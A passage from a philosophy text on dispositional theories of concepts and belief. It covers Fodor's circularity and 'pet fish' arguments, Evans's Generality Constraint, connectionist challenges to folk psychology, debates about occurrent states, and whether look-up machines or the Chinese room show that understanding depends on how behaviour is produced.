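Suppose that having the concept of a dog is being able to sort dogs from other things. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, someone could pass this test with the concept of a thing that barks and no concept of a dog. We could try to detect the difference by asking how the person would sort a silent dog or a barking seal. Fodor answered that for some pairs of concepts there could be no such case. The triangles are exactly the closed figures with three straight sides, so a person who sorts figures by their sides and one who sorts them by their angles would make the same piles in every possible situation. To tell the two people apart, we have to say that only one of them sorts the figures *as triangles*. But sorting figures as triangles requires the concept of a triangle, which is what the account was meant to explain.

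A defender of Price can reply that the two people differ in other ways. If someone covers the corners of a drawing with coins, the person who counts sides can answer at once, while the person who counts angles must first work out where the lines meet. They would also give different reasons for their answers. Multi-track dispositions can differ in all these ways, even if the two people sort the drawings into the same piles.

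This reply leads to another of Fodor's objections. If every conclusion a person would draw about dogs helps determine their concept of a dog, then two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts, and so are not really disagreeing. According to Stainton and Viger, one of Fodor's conditions on any theory is that people can share concepts. If only some conclusions count, a principle must pick them out. The traditional candidates are conclusions that follow from the meaning of the word alone, as "unmarried" seems to follow from "bachelor". Fodor thought nobody had explained what makes a conclusion follow in this way.

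Ryle would probably have refused to give a list. Two people can both know French without knowing all the same words, and perhaps they can both have the concept of a dog if each can do enough of the relevant things. People ordinarily credit one another with concepts in this way. But such a loose standard is less useful to a psychologist who wants laws about everyone who has a certain concept, because the people who meet it may have little else in common.

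Fodor gave a parallel argument about inference. Christopher Peacocke had proposed that to have the concept expressed by "and" is to find three inferences compelling because of their form: from "p and q" to "p", from "p and q" to "q", and from "p" together with "q" to "p and q". Fodor pointed out that someone might accept these inferences by reflex or because of a rare disease. Accepting them shows that someone has the concept only if they do so because they understand the sentences, and understanding "p and q" already requires the concept of conjunction. Peacocke's phrase "because of their form" was meant to avoid this circularity. Fodor replied that the logical form of "p and q" includes "and", so recognising it requires the concept, while grammatical form alone does not make an inference valid.

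The circularity argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to explain concepts in terms of something simpler. Ryle and Price were not trying to do this, and they could say that recognising dogs as dogs is an ability people learn and exercise, whether or not anyone can define it. Fodor's own definition is just as circular, since only someone with the concept of a dog can think about dogs as such. He also suggested that a person sorts by a certain criterion when a representation of that criterion plays "the right kind" of causal role in the sorting. This would remove the circularity if someone could specify the right kind of role without mentioning what the person has in mind.

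### Pet fish

Fodor's other main argument concerns how concepts combine. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a feature of thought that he called systematicity. People can also think far more thoughts than they could learn one by one. The standard explanation is that thoughts consist of concepts, and that what a thought is about depends on which concepts it contains and how they fit together. With ten names and five verbs like "loves", a person can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts from only fifteen concepts. Fodor argued that recognitional capacities do not combine in this way. His argument can be set out as follows:

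1. Nobody can recognise every fish, since some live where no one will ever see them and others look like stones. If having the concept of a fish requires a recognitional capacity, it can only be the capacity to recognise good examples in favourable conditions.
2. Suppose that a woman has this capacity for fish and for pets. She can recognise a trout in a clear stream as a fish, and a spaniel on a neighbour's sofa as a pet.
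3. A goldfish in a bowl is a good example of a pet fish. But it is a poor example of a pet, since nobody strokes it or takes it for walks, and a poor example of a fish, since most fish are not orange and do not live in bowls.
4. The conditions do not combine either. A stream is a good place to recognise fish and a bad place to recognise pets, while a bowl on a shelf suits pet fish but is not a typical setting for pets or for fish.
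5. So her two capacities do not guarantee that she can recognise a good example of a pet fish, even in conditions that favour it.
6. But if she has the concepts of a pet and a fish, she can think about pet fish. She can understand the news that her neighbour has bought one.
7. Therefore, having these concepts does not consist in having the two capacities.

Fodor also imagined a bluebird that flies at night. Daylight is best for seeing that something is blue, and night is best for finding night-fliers. The best way to identify this bird might be by a song that it alone sings after dark, but no one could predict that just from knowing how to recognise blue things and night-fliers.

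The woman might still infer that the goldfish is a pet fish from its gills and the fact that the neighbour keeps it for company. She would be using her knowledge of what makes something a fish or a pet, which goes beyond recognising good examples. Price could allow for this, because he included inference and intelligent talk among the manifestations of a concept. The example therefore counts more against the special place he gave to recognition than against his claim that a concept is a multi-track disposition. Fodor thought that inference faced the same problem, since people recognise valid arguments only when the form is clear, and nobody would spot the form of an argument with a premise half a million words long.

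Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, objected to the move from the fifth and sixth steps to the seventh. He accepted that recognitional capacities don't combine, but denied that a theory of concepts needs them to. Suppose that having the concept of red requires being able to recognise red things. Anyone with the concept of a red apple must then be able to recognise red things, because that concept contains the concept of red. It doesn't follow that they must also have a further capacity to recognise red apples, formed out of the capacities for red and for apples. Similarly, someone can have the concept of a water tank without being able to recognise one. A theory must rule out having the concept of a red apple without the concept of red, and Recanati's version does.

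This reply seems to meet the argument as Fodor stated it, but Price would have to restrict his demand for recognition to simple concepts. He would also need to explain why people who have two concepts can combine them, since abilities often fail to combine. For example, many people can pat their head and can rub their stomach but can't do both at once.

### The Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans tried to show how abilities could give thoughts a structure. He treated a thought as a complex of abilities instead of a sentence in the head. A man who thinks that Anna is tired uses an ability to think of Anna, which he could also use to think that Anna is hungry. He also uses an ability to think of someone as tired, which he could use to think that Ben is tired. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, quoted Evans's description of such a thought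 as lying at "the intersection of two series of thoughts", here one about Anna and the other about being tired.

Evans concluded that anyone who can think that *a* is F could also think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a conception, and that *b* is F, for every other thing *b* they can think of. He called this the Generality Constraint. It implies that whoever can think "*a* is F" and "*b* is G" can also think "*a* is G" and "*b* is F".

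Evans's 1981 example helps show what this requires of a thinker's inner organisation. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have a hundred separate dispositions, each for understanding one sentence. Another might have twenty, one for each word, and know how the words combine. Both understand all hundred sentences. But if they learn a new name from a couple of examples, only the second speaker will understand it with all ten predicates. If an injury destroys the second speaker's grasp of one name, that speaker will no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it.

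The first speaker technically satisfies the constraint, but on Evans's view, thoughts about Anna have a common structure only if a single state of the thinker helps to explain them all. The constraint allows that state to be a symbol that recurs in each thought about Anna, as Fodor supposed, or a piece of brain circuitry that looks nothing like a word. In 1991 the philosopher Martin Davies argued that any state that plays the same part in so many thoughts and inferences comes close enough to being a symbol. If he was right, Evans and Fodor disagree less about inner structure than it first appears, though they still disagree about whether the concept is the ability or the symbol.

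Evans and Fodor also gave the principle different roles. Fodor treated systematicity as an apparent psychological law that needs explaining, while Evans made the principle a condition for crediting someone with a thought at all. Lievers explains Evans's reason in *The Structure of Thoughts*. To know what it would be for "*a* is F" to be true, a thinker needs two pieces of knowledge, one about the object and one about the property, and each can combine with others. Evans added that the most basic way of thinking of an object involves knowing what distinguishes it from all others. Peacocke found this theory of identity questionable. According to Lievers, Peacocke argued instead that having a concept is knowing what it would take for something to be what the concept refers to. Someone who knows this for F and for *b*, and who understands how the two combine in a thought, knows enough to think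 that *b* is F. Peacocke's argument applies to numbers as readily as to people, but it assumes that thoughts consist of concepts.

It is also unclear how demanding the constraint is. Clapp and Duhau distinguished three things that Evans did not settle:

- What counts as being able to think something? A creature might be able to do it only when something nearby prompts it.
- What is it to entertain a thought? It might require knowing what would make the thought true, or only treating it as something that could be true.
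- How many recombinations must be possible? Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, which presumably include "Caesar is a prime number", and he conceded that human thought may only approximate to the ideal.

If all three requirements are strict, even people may not satisfy the constraint, but if all are lax, it rules out almost nothing. Anyone who uses the constraint to decide whether an animal or a machine has concepts therefore has to choose a version first and defend that choice.

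### Beliefs in a network

Fodor's view requires separate inner items for beliefs as well as for concepts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that common sense requires them too. In their account of common sense, each belief has a content, a person can gain or lose it more or less independently of other beliefs, and it can be active when others are not. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

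In their other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is normally a fact about which belief he used, and that he might have used only the one about the train even though he had long believed that the hotel was closed.

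Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network that seemed to have nothing corresponding to separate beliefs. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the rest. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two sentences it had not been trained on.

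The trained network had 68 weights and five biases, which are numbers the units add to their sums. None of these numbers belonged to just one sentence. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switched on eight input units, six of them shared. When the researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", many of its numbers differed from those of the first, and they could not identify any part of it as the added belief. They argued that it made no sense to ask whether the network used its information about fur when it answered a question about paws.

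They concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best models of human memory, there are no such things as beliefs. They took no position on whether these networks are the best models. A reader who is sure that people have beliefs can therefore use the argument as a reason to doubt that human memory works like this.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activations, but rejected this because a network has at most one such pattern at a time, while people keep many beliefs for years without using them. They also considered whether a belief might be a disposition to produce such a pattern, which is close to a dispositional view of belief. Such a disposition lasts as long as the network's weights do. But they objected that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs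 can.

In the main reply, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) denied that a belief needs a separate part of the network to have effects of its own. She compared a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that this gene causes the disease, even if its chemical structure is not a natural unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct item in a description of the network's weights. Egan suggested that a network's standing beliefs depend on its weights and its occurrent beliefs on its activations, a division that Chalmers (2025) also makes for current systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Egan added that Fodor's side had no complete account of standing beliefs either. A person has too many of them to store each one separately, so defenders of stored sentences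 had to treat most of them as dispositions.

Egan's comparison shows that beliefs needn't be easy to find in a network, but it doesn't explain how one of Clouseau's beliefs could be active without the other. Forster and Saidel (1994) addressed this in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* with a model in which two representations share the same units and connections, but one can be active without the other. A critic can object that whatever is separately active in such a model isn't truly spread across the whole network. The original network is also a poor test of the Clouseau example, because it evaluates one sentence at a time and never infers one sentence from two others.

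We may also be able to distinguish Clouseau's beliefs without looking inside him. Suppose someone tells him that the train is running after all. If he had relied only on his belief about the train, he would probably doubt his conclusion until he remembered the hotel. If he had relied only on his belief about the hotel, the news would not trouble him. Ramsey and colleagues could say that something inside him must explain this difference. But they admitted that networks like theirs might store beliefs separately in some undiscovered way, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument.

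## What makes a mental state occurrent, and whether understanding needs one

The argument over Clouseau relied on the assumption that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Philosophers often use "occurrent" to mark this contrast, but Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, pointed out that nobody had explained the contrast in much detail. He found two definitions in common use. The first defines occurrent states as conscious states. The second defines non-occurrent states as dispositions and occurrent states as their manifestations. Bartlett rejected both and proposed that occurrent states are active states.

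A skater steers around thin ice while thinking about her job. The three definitions differ on whether her belief that the ice is thin is occurrent. On the first, it isn't, because it isn't conscious. On the second, her steering is an occurrence that manifests the belief, but the belief itself isn't occurrent. On the third, the belief is occurrent if something in her that stores it is now active.

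### Conscious states

The first definition works well for the woman who realises in a meeting that she has left the oven on, but less well if some mental activity is unconscious. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described a person who is stuck on a problem, goes on holiday, swims and walks all day without thinking about it, and sees the answer when she returns. Suppose her problem was that she was sure Anna was at home last night and also sure that Anna's car was in town, although the car should have been at home if Anna was. She now sees that the car had to be there only if nobody had borrowed it. It is natural to think that she worked this out while she was away, through a mental process with a definite content.

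The example isn't conclusive, because she may have forgotten a misleading assumption and then solved the problem quickly once she got home. Conversation is a better example. People give sensible replies without consciously composing them, so the process that selects their words must be happening as they speak. Strawson pointed out that someone who thinks only experience is truly mental will still say these processes are no more mental than those in a pocket calculator. That reply saves the definition, but psychologists would then need another word for the difference between a belief that is guiding the skater and one that is not.

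### Manifestations of dispositions

The second definition suits rubber bands, whose elasticity manifests in stretching, which is an event. But some mental dispositions manifest in standing states. If a gullible man reads in a newspaper that a comet caused the Black Death and believes it for thirty years, his belief manifests his gullibility, but it isn't going on while he sleeps.

Some states also seem to be both dispositions and occurrences. Ryle had argued that a skill is a disposition and therefore not a happening. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Alston (1971) replied that Ryle had confused the meaning of a word with the nature of the thing it applies to. People might once have used "electric current" to mean only whatever passes through a wire in certain conditions and shocks a finger that touches it. The current could still have consisted of moving particles, even though their concept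 included nothing about them. Similarly, "he believes that his boss is coming to dinner" might mean only that he would buy Scotch if he wanted to please his boss and knew he was out of it, and so on. The belief itself could still have features that these conditionals don't describe.

Alston preferred to count two of a thing's states as one if they contribute in exactly the same way to what the thing can cause or undergo. On this principle, a window's fragility is its crystal structure, and a belief is whatever structure in the person underlies the dispositions that go with it. The alternative he considered was to count a different state for every description with a different meaning. A window would then have infinitely many states, because it is disposed to shatter slightly differently for each force and angle of blow. Beliefs would multiply states in the same way. Someone who believes that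 a plane leaves for Paris at 11.30 might try to board it if they wanted to go to Paris, or try to plant a bomb on it if they wanted to stop all flights there. It is hard to accept that acquiring this one belief puts a person into a new state for every desire they could conceivably have. Alston claimed only that his way of counting was reasonable, which was enough to show that Ryle could not take the opposite for granted.

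A crystal structure is not an occurrence either, so Alston needed further examples. When we say that a tennis player is attending to her stroke, we may only be saying what she is ready to do. But her attention begins and ends within a moment, and Alston thought that this makes it an occurrence, just as a flash of light is one even if it is steady while it lasts. He also described a man concentrating on building a bookcase, who is ready at one stage to steady a board if it slips, and at another to adjust his hammer if he hits a nail crookedly. The man's attention is a process made up of a series of dispositions.

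The bookcase is the more convincing example because the builder's readiness changes as the work proceeds, and this change is something that goes on. A state is not an occurrence just because it is brief, or the short-lived stickiness of sealing wax would be one. If Alston was right, Ryle could not show that there are no inner episodes just by analysing mental words. But as Alston recognised, Ryle's regress arguments, if sound, concern what attention and intelligence are, and not only what the words mean.

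### Active states

Bartlett's proposal depends on what counts as activity, which he took to be marked fluctuations in the neural properties of the state itself. Alston's example of a steady tightness in the throat is a good test, because the sensation does not change while it lasts. Alston thought it was an occurrence only in the sense of being brief. On Bartlett's account it could also be active, because an unchanging sensation may depend on neurons that keep firing, just as a held organ note sounds the same while the air in the pipe vibrates hundreds of times a second.

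Stored beliefs also depend on ongoing processes in the brain, such as the chemical upkeep of its cells, so Bartlett has to distinguish the fluctuations that matter from those that don't. Alston saw no reason in principle why a disposition could not be based on a very rapid cycle. If a cycle takes a ten-thousandth of a second and the person takes a tenth of a second to react, the person will react the same way whenever the stimulus comes. A belief stored this way would be active throughout a night's sleep on Bartlett's definition, though the person was not using it.

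Alternatively, a state could count as active when it is interacting with other mental states, or with the processes that bring in information and produce behaviour. The sleeper's belief would then be idle, however fast its basis was cycling, and the skater's belief would be occurrent because it is affecting how she steers. This account seems closer to what people want to know when they ask which belief Clouseau used. It is less suited to sensations, because an ache that briefly affected nothing else would not be occurrent, though most people would say it was still going on.

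A familiar argument holds that conscious experiences cannot be functional states because experiences are occurrent and functional states are dispositional. In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, Bartlett thought that this argument fails as it stands but succeeds if occurrent states are processes, as he defines them. A functional state is defined by its causal role, which specifies what the state would bring about in various conditions, and a thing can have such a role while nothing is happening in it. Bartlett concluded that functionalists can answer only by giving up the idea that a functional state is nothing more than an abstract causal role.

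### Hacker's objection to all the categories

In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, Hacker argued that believing is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. People constantly give reasons for what they believe, but nobody can have reasons for a sensation, only causes. By a mental state he meant a state of consciousness, such as anxiety or concentration. A friend's visit can interrupt a man's anxiety, which returns when the friend leaves, but the visit does not interrupt his belief that he owes money. Those who call belief a standing state can accept this, since they do not mean a state of consciousness.

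Hacker's case against treating belief as a disposition relies partly on the ordinary use of the word "disposition" for traits of character. Nobody has an irritable disposition for just two minutes, or has one without ever getting irritated, but a person can believe something for two minutes and never show it. Ryle's defenders can answer that he used the word more broadly, for tendencies of any kind.

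A frightened man in Stalin's Russia could sensibly have thought, "I tend to act as if Stalin were a benevolent leader, but he isn't," but not, "I believe that Stalin is a benevolent leader, but he isn't." So believing something is different from tending to act as if it were true. This is a good objection to Braithwaite's theory, but Price's longer list of the manifestations of belief provides an answer. The frightened man isn't surprised by news of an execution and draws no comforting conclusions in private, so he lacks some of the dispositions of a believer. If he had them all, he would also be disposed to judge that Stalin was benevolent, and adding "but he isn't" would conflict with that.

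Hacker doubted that we would learn much about belief by assigning it to any category, and recommended looking at how people use the verb. Speakers often say "I believe" to signal that the evidence falls short of certainty or that they are passing on what others have said, and sometimes to announce a commitment. These are good observations about speakers, but they do less to explain what makes it true that a sleeping person has beliefs.

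Hacker also criticised the philosopher L. J. Cohen's theory, which combines two of the categories by holding that to believe something is to be disposed to feel it to be true when one considers the matter. Hacker objected that to feel that something is true is to have a hunch, and someone who sees a wet pavement has no hunch that it has been raining. Cohen could reply that he meant the conviction one feels when considering something one accepts, which need not be a hunch. His theory makes belief a disposition that only a creature with feelings can have.

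### Two listeners

Perhaps understanding requires experience too. Strawson compared two men listening to the news in French: Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English. Both hear the same sounds, but it seems obvious that listening is a different experience for Jacques. Strawson (2011), in *Cognitive phenomenology*, used the term "propositional meaning-experience" for the experience of words as meaning something, which Jacques has and Jack lacks.

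Dodd (2013), in *Realism and Anti-Realism about experiences of understanding*, tried to state exactly what this claim involves. He suggested that a group of experiences forms a basic type if it meets three conditions:

- Each experience in the group feels similar to all the others.
- Each feels different from every experience outside the group.
- Each feels different from any combination of experiences outside the group that a person could have separately.

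Headaches meet the first two conditions. Dipping a finger in water at exactly 20°C meets the first but not the second, because water at 19.9°C feels the same. The third condition is the hardest for Strawson's side to establish. Jacques can hear where one word stops and the next begins, the report may call up images, and he may feel bored or alarmed by it. If these differences together explain the contrast with Jack, there is no need to posit a further experience of understanding. Jesse Prinz and Michael Tye, among others, think the contrast has an explanation of this general kind. Dodd argued that a distinct type of experience explains it better.

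In *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, Nes defended the related view that following speech is a perceptual achievement, like seeing that someone is sad, and that grasping the meaning is part of what the experience is like. This is similar to Ryle's account of hearing "Lillibullero", on which a person who knows the tune hears it differently. But even if grasping the meaning shapes the experience, it doesn't follow that the experience is necessary for grasping the meaning.

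Two of Dodd's clarifications help the dispositional side. He imagined a person who listens to French and seems to understand it, but later discovers that he had got the language badly wrong. His experience while listening could still have differed from that of someone who knew no French, so the experience is not enough for correct understanding. Dodd also allowed that people can understand something without being aware of it and find out afterwards, though he set such cases aside because they don't produce the intuition he wanted to explain. Together, the two clarifications suggest that a sense of understanding and understanding itself can each occur without the other. The experience would then be a usual sign of understanding and not part of it, like the relief of Wittgenstein's pupil or the readiness that Price felt before he found the right word.

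Strawson could object that this leaves out what happens in Jacques while he listens. Jacques knows French even when he is asleep, but when he listens he also takes in one sentence after another. Alston's bookcase suggests an answer. When Jacques hears that the rail strike will end tonight, he becomes ready to tell his wife that she can take the train tomorrow, and to be surprised if the station is closed. The next sentence makes him ready for something else. Following the news is therefore a process, and a dispositional theorist can describe it without mentioning any special experience. Whether a listener could go through the whole process with no experience at all is harder to settle, and depends on how closely mind and consciousness are connected.

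### Searle's connection principle

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that an unconscious state is mental only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. This is known as the connection principle. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. People always think of a thing in some particular way. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, if he has never heard that water is H₂O.
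2. Facts about his neurons and his behaviour do not settle which way he is thinking of it.
3. While a belief or desire is unconscious, nothing exists in the man except neurons and what they do.
4. But an unconscious desire for water is still a desire for water, and not for H₂O.
5. So it must have this character because the neurons can produce a conscious desire for water.

Searle described an unconscious belief as a capacity of the brain to cause conscious thoughts and behaviour, which makes it a kind of disposition. Unlike Ryle, he treated conscious thought as essential, much as Cook Wilson did in his account of knowledge.

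A dispositional theorist would reject the second step. The man who wants water will drink from the tap but may refuse a bottle labelled "H₂O", and if he learns some chemistry he will accept the bottle. Searle would answer that behaviour always allows more than one interpretation. That may be true of any short stretch of behaviour, but he would have to show that it is also true of everything the man would say, infer and be surprised by, taken together. The phrase "in principle" is also unclear. If a brain injury permanently prevents a memory from becoming conscious, but the memory still affects the patient's choices, it is unclear whether the memory is mental under Searle's principle.

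Strawson was inclined to go further. He imagined a man, Louis, who is in a dreamless sleep. Louis believes that water is wet, and Strawson compared this fact to the fact that a compact disc on a shelf is a recording of a Beethoven quartet. Just as there is no music in the room until someone plays the disc, on this view there is nothing mental in Louis until he has some experience. If a machine turned Louis's brain activity into a light show, the same brain structures would produce patterns of light instead of thoughts, so Strawson thought that these structures have no mental content in themselves. He presented this as an intuition, not an argument.

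The comparison is persuasive about music because music consists of sounds, but whether belief consists of experiences is the point in dispute. A dispositional theorist can also accept what Strawson suggested about the light show, because what a thing can do may depend on other things. A key can open a door only if there is a lock it fits, and Louis's brain can make him reach for a towel only while it is connected to the rest of him. The belief that water is wet belongs to Louis, not to a structure in his brain.

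### Systems without experience

Suppose that a machine has no experience at all. The definitions of an occurrent state make very different demands on it:

- If occurrent states are conscious states, the machine has none, however much is going on inside it. It could still have standing beliefs, but not if Searle's principle is true.
- If they are manifestations of dispositions, the machine needs only suitable dispositions and events that manifest them. A pocket calculator that displays 323 when someone enters 17 × 19 manifests a disposition to give correct products. This demand is so easy to meet that the real question is whether the disposition amounts to understanding.
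- If they are active states, something must be happening in the machine, as it is when a neural network computes its activations. But the machine must also have mental states in the first place, and the definition does not say what would give it any.

Ryle and Price did not require a special experience for understanding, but both counted feelings among the manifestations of belief. A machine that felt nothing could draw conclusions and paraphrase a sentence, but it could not feel surprise. It would lack part of the pattern they described, and neither of them said how much of that pattern a believer can lack. Understanding a word seems to depend less on feelings than belief does, since most of the evidence for understanding is how someone uses and explains the word.

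Strawson thought that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. He described a machine that gives kind answers to personal questions, and said that it is not really kind because there is nobody there. He suggested that we might deny that a computer really plays chess for the same reason. Kindness involves caring about someone, so a dispositional theorist can agree that the first machine is not kind. It is much less clear that playing chess or understanding a sentence requires any such feeling.

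## Whether it matters how the behaviour is produced

Even if a machine could understand a sentence without feeling anything, it might still matter what goes on inside it. Two chess programs could make the same move in every possible position, one by working out what would follow and the other by looking the position up in an enormous list. Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, "our inquiry is not into causes" but into capacities, skills and habits. By that standard the two programs seem to play equally well, but many people would say only the first plays intelligently.

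### What lies behind a disposition

Ryle's lack of interest in causes went with his view that a disposition statement is an inference-ticket and reports no state of affairs. On this view, a fragile glass and a toughened one need not differ in any factual way while nobody drops either. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, found this incredible, as did the Australian philosopher David Armstrong. A. J. Ayer said that Ryle's tickets are worth having only if the trains run. Something about the fragile glass must make it safe to infer that it would break if dropped. Like Alston, Armstrong identified a disposition with its categorical basis, so that being fragile is an inner state that helps to cause the breaking. He similarly thought of beliefs as brain states that cause behaviour.

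Mellor also considered things that lose a disposition just when someone tests it. Suppose dropping a fragile glass would instantly toughen it. The glass is fragile now, but the conditional "it would break if someone dropped it" is false. We can repair the conditional by saying that the glass would break if someone dropped it *and it stayed fragile*. But the repaired version makes sense only if "it is fragile" can be true or false in its own right. If conditionals about beliefs need the same repair, Ryle can't use them to show that statements about beliefs report no facts.

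The repair also gives a partial answer to Kripke's problem about the person who forgets to carry in long sums. On Mellor's account, long numbers make this person temporarily lose the disposition to add, and they would have got the right answer if they had kept it. So someone can mean addition by "plus" and still make mistakes. But a person who followed some odd rule for long numbers would also give the answers that rule requires for as long as they kept the disposition to follow it. Mellor explained why one rule is correct by appealing to a further disposition, to use "plus" as other people do.

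Mellor did not conclude that all fragile things share an inner state. Glass may be fragile because of one structure and china because of another. If understanding French is like this, Jacques and Jack must differ inside even while both are asleep, but two people who understand French need not be alike inside. Ryle could accept this and still hold that any structure will do, provided it supports the right dispositions.

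### A machine that looks up its replies

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tried to show that how behaviour is produced does matter. He argued against a refined version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The refined version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The usual objections to behaviourism do not work against this definition. A super-Spartan who hid her intelligence would still have the capacity, and it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being so.

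Block therefore described a machine that has the capacity and, he thought, no intelligence:

1. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. A very large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second party replies sensibly. To give the machine a personality, they might choose replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
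3. The team records all these strings in the machine.
4. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
5. When the judge types another, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on.

Block thought this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass Ryle's test for telling skill from luck, which is to ask what else the player would do. The machine would return to a joke from ten minutes earlier or correct its own mistake, because the team has provided for every conversation in which that happens.

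Block claimed only that at least one way of producing the behaviour rules intelligence out. This does not require intelligent beings to work as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their psychologists found different mechanisms in them. Block considered the machine unintelligent because its processing was too simple, not because the team had thought of the replies first. If the machine had come together by a cosmic accident, its processing would be just as simple and it would be just as stupid. He admitted that he could not say much about what richer processing consists in.

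To show that he was not changing the meaning of "intelligent", Block described a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. We stop calling Jones a genius when we find out, but the example doesn't quite show that we care about causes for their own sake. Jones would lose if he played only one grandmaster, so he lacks a capacity that good players have. The look-up machine has no such weakness, at least within its hour.

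### Can an impossible machine refute a theory?

Nobody could build the machine. Programs that process language divide text into word-pieces, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. The number of strings 100 pieces long is then

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰,

whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A more economical machine would store just one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 100 pieces, that still leaves about 10²³⁵ branches. With one atom for each string, the first table could cover exchanges of only about 17 pieces, or roughly a dozen English words. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

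Block replied that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible, because the theory he was attacking is about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, in our universe or in any other we can coherently describe. He compared the theory to a definition of life that unexpectedly counted paper clips as alive. He added that the machine might be physically possible after all, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space.

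The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that physics rules out such machines for conversations beyond a certain length, partly because signals take time to cross a very large memory. If he is right, anything that converses freely at length is not doing so by memorising, and its conversation remains good evidence of intelligence. Block could accept this, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence, not a method of detecting it.

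A bolder answer is that the machine never had the right disposition, because a genuine disposition must be robust in the actual world, even when the conversation runs over time or something unexpected is in the news. The look-up machine stops at the end of its hour and contains nothing about events after the team finished it. Block pointed out that nobody could get through a 500-year test either, and that an intelligent castaway may know nothing of the last 25 years. But the castaway can catch up when a ship arrives, whereas the machine would need a new set of strings. Someone could imagine a bigger machine that already contained those strings, but it would be even further from anything that could exist.

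Whether this answer succeeds depends on what the dispositional theorist is trying to do. Ryle was describing how people judge one another in the world as it is, so he can reasonably ignore machines larger than the universe, but a philosopher who wants to define intelligence by behaviour in every conceivable case cannot ignore them. Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that the system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block observed that anyone who adds this condition already accepts that it matters how the system produces its replies.

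### The Chinese room

Block objected to one very simple kind of processing, but Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program, however elaborate, is enough for understanding. He discussed a program by Roger Schank that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers that he didn't. That isn't in the story, but the program has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

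Searle imagined running the program himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to others, based only on their shapes. He knows no Chinese, but with practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers English questions equally well, and he understands those. Since he has everything the program could give a computer and still understands no Chinese, he concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding.

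According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argued that everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is too quick, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. A woman's immune system can distinguish two viruses that she has never heard of. Searle added that the part of him that deals with Chinese would know only that one squiggle follows another, while the part that deals with English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But this describes what Searle would notice about the squiggles, and the systems reply attributes understanding to the system, not to him. He was right, however, that the reply's supporters had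 little reason to credit the system with understanding other than its program and its answers, and the question was whether those are enough.

Ryle could agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, without considering how the man arrives at his answers. Someone who understood Chinese could translate the questions into English, and would run if a note in Chinese warned of a fire. The man can do neither, and the whole system can only exchange characters for other characters. Ryle and Searle would disagree only if the system had the missing abilities, for instance if the program controlled a robot that fetched a hamburger when someone asked for one in Chinese. Searle considered such a robot and thought it would make no difference, since a man inside it would still only be matching shapes.

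Block took a position between the two. He doubted that a robot would share your thoughts if a small person inside it used a manual about your psychology to work out what you would say. But he held that some systems with people inside them could be intelligent, if the systems' inner states caused one another the way our mental states do.

### Belief on the model of a personality trait

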